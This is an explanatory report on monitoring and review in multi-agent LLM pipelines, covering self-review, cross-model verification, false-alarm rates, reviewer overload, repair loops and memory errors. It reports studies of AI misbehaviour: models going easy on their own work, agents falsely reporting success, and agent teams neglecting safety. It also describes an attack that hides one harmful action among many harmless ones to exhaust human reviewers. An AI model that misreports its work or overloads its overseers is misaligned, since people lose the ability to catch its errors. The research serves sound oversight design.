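| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
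| None | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini found the most errors but also rejected 18 of its own 52 correct solutions. This did little damage only because Gemini kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed to a wrong answer. Review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer, was significantly better than no review, but its advantage over self-review could be due to chance. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems, didn't change any final answers but doubled the number of tokens used.

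### The effect of the conversation

A conversation also contains earlier plans and assumptions that could mislead a reviewer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the same conversation, in a new one and by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Song then planted five errors in each and analysed 900 review sessions.

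The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, was 27.1% when Claude reviewed its own work in the same conversation and 28.6% in a new one. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0%. None of the other scores differed significantly from Claude's 28.6%. All of the scores are probably too low, because reviewers lost points for reporting real errors that Song hadn't planted.

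Song's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the conversation, because the reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request. With only 30 pieces, Song could also have missed a modest benefit. Khullar and colleagues found larger effects, but their models rated or approved a finished action, while Song's reviewers had to look for errors. An instruction to find faults may counteract some of the leniency.

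Repeating a review in the same conversation works less well than reviewing in a new one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier paper based on the same 30 pieces, reports an F1 of 21.7% for the repeated review, significantly below the 28.6% for a review in a new conversation.

### When the agent outgrows its checker

A checker's accuracy also depends on the model it checks. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions.

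Harder problems made verifiers more likely to reject correct answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so when their own solution was wrong, they rejected a right answer. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they caught wrong answers, which depended more on the strength of the model that wrote the answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

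Upgrading the agent can therefore increase the number of undetected errors. Suppose a new assessor halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, but the checker's catch rate falls from 68% to 17%. Undetected errors then rise from 6.4% of cases to 8.3%. The company should measure the catch rate again whenever it changes either model.

A stronger verifier doesn't always fix this. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' accuracy rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at about 65%, where guessing gives 50%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier made little difference when the solutions came from strong models. Today's verifiers and the agents they check are all much better than either of these models.

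### Which kinds of separation help?

The check should run in a new conversation by default. This removes the self-attribution effect that Khullar and colleagues measured, and it uses fewer resources than other forms of separation, adding at most one call.

Using a different model has the broadest support. Lu and colleagues compared verifiers by their gain, defined as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

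If an agent is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the verifier's gain is 15 percentage points. Across 37 models, gains were largest when the verifier came from a different model family from the agent and smallest when a model checked itself. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for older families.

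Lu and colleagues also found that a model accepted another model's errors more often when their solutions were more similar. This finding and the high correlations between some companies' models suggest choosing a checker by its measured errors rather than its brand.

The benefit of using a different model can be hard to separate from the benefit of using a better one. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the 4.1-point difference could be due to chance. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because it matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

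Changing the question can help even when the model stays the same. Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A separate call then checks for that detail without being given either answer, and a final call determines which answer the observation supports. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best method that had the model solve the problem again. In Nadia's case, the equivalent would be to ask the checker how many people she led according to her résumé, without showing it the figure 14.

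Extra votes from one model can't remove errors it makes every time, and Peng and colleagues found that the improvement levelled off after three to five votes.

A second model adds little if it is much weaker than the agent, as Llama was, or if neither model has the information needed to settle the question. It can also add false alarms. If two verifiers each wrongly reject 5% of good forms, and their errors are independent, a gate that blocks any form that either one rejects will block almost 10% of good forms. Verifiers also differ in strictness, depending on the task. In Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 was strict about coding but lenient about research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the reverse.

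A company can measure the value of a second checker by testing it on the same planted errors and expert-labelled forms as the first. The company should count the errors that only the second checker catches and the good forms that only the second checker rejects.

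## What should follow an alarm, and what if reviewers cannot keep up?

How a person or program should respond to an alarm depends on how likely the alarm is to be right. When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is fairly accurate. Checking every alarm takes time, and reviewers who fall behind miss real errors.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10,000 handoffs pass through a gate, and 2% of them contain an error. The monitor catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the clean handoffs.

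| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoffs with an error | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Clean handoffs | 9,800 | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about one in four, are right. If π is the share of handoffs with an error, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

Catching every error would raise this share only to 29%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 62%.

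Tests often hide the problem because they contain far more errors than real use does. If half the handoffs in a test were faulty, 94% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of tools that look for agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector the paper tested had a respectable area under the ROC curve of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

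Fact-checkers have the same difficulty. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for false citations in scientific papers. If 2% of citations were false, only about 16% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags would be right, the best result among the independent tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the false citations, compared with Gemini's 48%, but it also flagged more genuine ones, so only about 10% of its flags would be right.

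False alarms add up along a pipeline. If a check follows each of the four hiring agents, and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a clean application, the application has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Of 9,800 clean applications, about 1,800 would trigger one. In practice, alarms tend to cluster. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), 5% of calls were flagged. If the flags were independent, 69% of runs would have had at least one, but only 59% did. For the same number of alarms, clustering reduces how many applicants are affected but not how much reviewers have to read.

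### More cases than reviews

*Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* shows what can happen when auditors can't review every case. It simulates a disaster in which GPT-4o-mini decides who gets scarce hospital beds. The patients come in counterfactual pairs with the same medical needs and story. They differ only in nationality, religion, body type or an indirect signal such as their brand of phone. Different outcomes within a pair count as bias.

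In one condition, a single agent assessed each patient, allocated the bed and audited its own decision, all in one call. In the other, nine agents shared the work: four assessors, three allocators and two auditors. The simulation also varied how quickly patients arrived, whether there were five or eight beds, and whether the auditors could review one case per time step or practically all of them. It covered 192 episodes and 2,304 pairs.

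Dividing the work made little difference to bias. The single agent treated 79 of 1,152 pairs unequally (6.9%), and the nine-agent pipeline treated 70 of 1,152 unequally (6.1%). Chance could easily explain that difference. Some of the unequal outcomes may also be due to chance, because the study didn't measure a noise floor.

Audit capacity mattered much more. The table shows what happened to the biased pairs in the nine-agent pipeline. The last column comes from a follow-up in which the overloaded auditors received a better-ordered queue.

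| Share of biased pairs | Enough capacity | Overloaded | Overloaded, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed (coverage) | 100% | 65.6% | 91.7% |
| Caught, of those reviewed (judgement) | 81.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Caught, of all biased pairs (catch rate) | 81.6% | 56.2% | 79.2% |
| Missed | 18.4% | 43.8% | 20.8% |

The catch rate is coverage (the share of biased pairs that auditors review) multiplied by judgement (the share of those reviewed pairs that they correctly identify as biased). For the overloaded auditors this is 0.656 × 0.857 = 0.562, so they missed 43.8% of the biased pairs. The percentages correspond to 32 biased pairs, of which the auditors never reviewed 11 and misjudged three, so they could have caught at most three more with better judgement.

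The auditors' judgement didn't measurably decline under load, though with so few pairs the study could have missed a moderate change. One would expect this of a language model, which handles each review in a separate call and doesn't get tired, but people may well behave differently.

In the follow-up, the auditors first reviewed decisions that refused a bed or gave a protected attribute as a reason. Coverage rose to 91.7% without extra capacity. The catch rate also rose, but there were only about 24 biased pairs, and the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.092). Putting refusals first makes sense here because an unequal pair will often include a refusal. In hiring, where most applicants are rejected, the same rule would do much less to shorten the queue.

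The single agent flagged fewer than 1% of its own decisions, which fits models' leniency towards their own recent work. The separate auditors flagged 7% to 62%, depending on which of five rules they were applying, such as a ban on discrimination or a ban on reasons based on invented facts. The study doesn't report how many of these flags were justified, so the higher rates aren't necessarily better. These results come from one older model and may not hold for others.

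### Which cases to check first

When reviewers cannot check every answer, starting with those that the model seems least sure about does little to find confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested different review queues for answers to financial questions, assuming that reviewers could check 20% of them. Queues based on visible uncertainty caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while a random selection would have caught about 20%. Queues based on signals from inside the model caught 26% to 40%, but a company can use them only if it has access to the model's internals.

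The choice of ranking tool can greatly affect how many errors reviewers catch. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) ranked agent runs by the risk that the agent had wrongly reported success. A reviewer who read the 10% ranked riskiest would find 72% of the false reports if a simple text classifier did the ranking, but only 13% if the best language-model judge did. Half the runs in the classifier's top 10% were still false alarms.

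*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the review order should also depend on how much harm an error would do, how long a review takes and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. A possible error in Nadia's team size deserves attention before a probable spelling mistake in the writer's draft, especially if the company is about to reject her. On the paper's own benchmark, however, this ordering nearly tied with ordering by risk alone on one of the main measures.

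Any ranking can leave the same kinds of cases at the bottom every time, so a company should also review a small random sample. Otherwise it won't find out what the ranking misses.

### When the reviewers are people

Reviewers would need 43 hours to check the 650 alarms in the opening example if they took four minutes per item, as Seo and colleagues did. They would spend about 33 of those hours on false alarms.

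Sending more cases to tired reviewers can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files. Turan assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, the capacity, and that reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Turan didn't measure how quickly real people tire, so the best rate for a real team is unknown.

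An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give such an attack a 40% chance of success against a policy that sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. The report also recommends slipping known errors into the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch at normal speed and with plenty of time. A large gap would suggest that the workload is hurting their judgement, which a measure of coverage can't detect.

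A company could also have a language model screen the outputs before people see them, but an overcautious model creates more work for reviewers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving such models a detailed trace cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half the outputs are faulty, the extra detail is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% are faulty, a missed error must be about 735 times as harmful. An easier improvement was to label each piece of evidence with the option it described, which cut false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

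### Choosing a response

Flagging a biased decision doesn't change it. In the triage simulation, about 49 of the 70 unequal outcomes in the nine-agent pipeline were flagged but remained unequal.

| Response | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost nothing | The error still reaches the decision |
| Warn the next agent | A little extra text | The agent ignores the warning |
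| Block the output | Delay | A false alarm stops a sound application |
| Rerun the agent | More model calls | The agent makes the same mistake again |
| Correct the output | A trustworthy source for the right value | The source is wrong, or a later agent loses the correction |
| Quarantine stored memory | Tracing and rechecking everything based on it | A summary still contains the error |
| Send it to a person | Staff time and a longer wait | The reviewer is overloaded or too trusting |

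In the opening example, blocking every flagged handoff would stop 160 errors and hold up 490 clean ones. If the alternative is to let everything through, blocking is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless delay. This is probably true of an error in a rejection that nobody will reconsider, but not of a typo in an internal note. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and reserving human review for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

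When a number is wrong and a reliable source has the correct one, the monitor should usually correct the next agent's input directly and log the change, because agents in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline often lost corrections given as instructions. A bias alarm doesn't provide a correct value, so a person should decide the case while the company investigates the agent.

If the agent has to fix the error itself, the wording of the alarm matters. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) found that, in a text-based game, messages giving the location of the error, the rejected value and the valid alternatives worked much better than a plain error message. Giving the location without the alternatives wasn't enough. "The form gives a team of 14, but the résumé gives 4" is therefore a better alarm than "form rejected".

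Rerunning an agent fixes only random errors, and it can waste a lot of computation. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline in which each stage samples a model repeatedly until it is confident enough. A difficult case could reach the sampling limit at all three stages, using about 300 calls with the recommended settings, and then go to a person anyway. The paper suggests sending a case to a person as soon as one stage reaches its limit.

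### Repairs that satisfy only the checker

Many pipelines repeat checking and repair until the checker accepts the result. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a faulty form 20% of the time, and the agent submits five faulty versions in a row. If the checker's verdicts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of them, ending the loop with a form that is still wrong, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

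Repairs can also damage correct work. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe the effect of one round of repair as

Q′ = Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Q is the share of outputs that are correct before repair, and Q′ is the share afterwards. A repair fixes a faulty output with probability α and breaks a correct one with probability β. Repair therefore raises the share of correct outputs (Q′ > Q) only if Q is below α/(α + β).

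This makes false alarms more harmful than they seem. Suppose a repair fixes 60% of faulty outputs and breaks 20% of correct ones. Applied to the 650 flagged handoffs, it would fix 96 of the 160 faulty ones and break 98 of the 490 correct ones. The pipeline would end up with two more faulty handoffs than if it had ignored the alarms.

Wu and colleagues tested repair loops on school mathematics with a small Qwen model. In a deliberately difficult set-up with mismatched prompts, 70.0% of the model's first answers were right, but only 11.6% were right after five compulsory rounds of repair. In 55% of the cases, a repair turned a correct solution into a wrong one, and the checker approved 24% of these harmful repairs by majority vote. Under favourable conditions, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%. Newer models would probably do less damage.

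Even with a much more accurate checker, five compulsory rounds of repair still cut accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. A simple safeguard was to keep the earlier version unless the new one got at least five more of the checker's eight votes. With this rule, accuracy in all seven settings was no more than about two percentage points below what it was without repair, though the rule gave up some of the improvement under favourable conditions. In a hiring pipeline, a company could allow one repair, compare the result with the original source and send any remaining dispute to a person.

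### Errors that stay in memory

An error in an agent's memory can affect later decisions even after someone corrects the original. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends flagging everything the faulty agent stored during the session. Other agents should then disregard any of this material they have read until a new check clears it.

Removing only the original record isn't enough. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents an invented secret, let the software summarise the agents' memories and then deleted the record that contained the secret. In the main test, a small Qwen model revealed the secret in about two thirds of cases when asked one direct question. Models that had never received the secret never guessed it. In another test, no record contained the full secret, but separate records held its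 parts and a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed it in 62% to 99% of cases.

Similarly, if someone corrects Nadia's team size from 14 to 4, a stored summary might still call her "an experienced manager of large teams". For this reason, *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) treats every item derived from a corrected memory as out of date until the system has withdrawn and repaired it.

Saleh and colleagues found no remaining leaks when they removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record. But their software had a complete list of those summaries, which a real pipeline may not have. Few systems are ready for this kind of repair. A survey of agent memory, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found a way to undo changes in only 27 of 435 works, and none of the works it classified reported how often recovery succeeded.

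### Whose job is it?

An agent may notice a problem and do nothing because the faulty part belongs to another agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) calls this diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single Claude agent with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In the other, they built a news recommender that had to balance gaining page views against limiting misinformation. The study tested five models, with roughly 30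 runs for each model and set-up.

Teams usually chose less safe compromises than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. A language model that read the transcripts found that the Mythos Preview teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task they accounted for 16%, which could be due to chance, so diffusion of responsibility doesn't fully explain why teams chose less safe compromises.

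The table shows how much different arrangements improved on the ordinary team, averaged over the five models. Improvements are in percentage points, measured on the share of sepsis cases caught or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
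| Team with a written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Naming a lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but barely helped on the news task, where combining a lead with a written specification worked better. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

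The experiments used only Claude models, and the teams had more freedom than a fixed hiring pipeline, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, a company could easily copy the arrangement that worked best by writing down what counts as an unacceptable error and naming one agent or person to test the whole pipeline and respond to its alarms. If it names a person, Reid and colleagues would also give them authority to stop the pipeline and reverse its actions.
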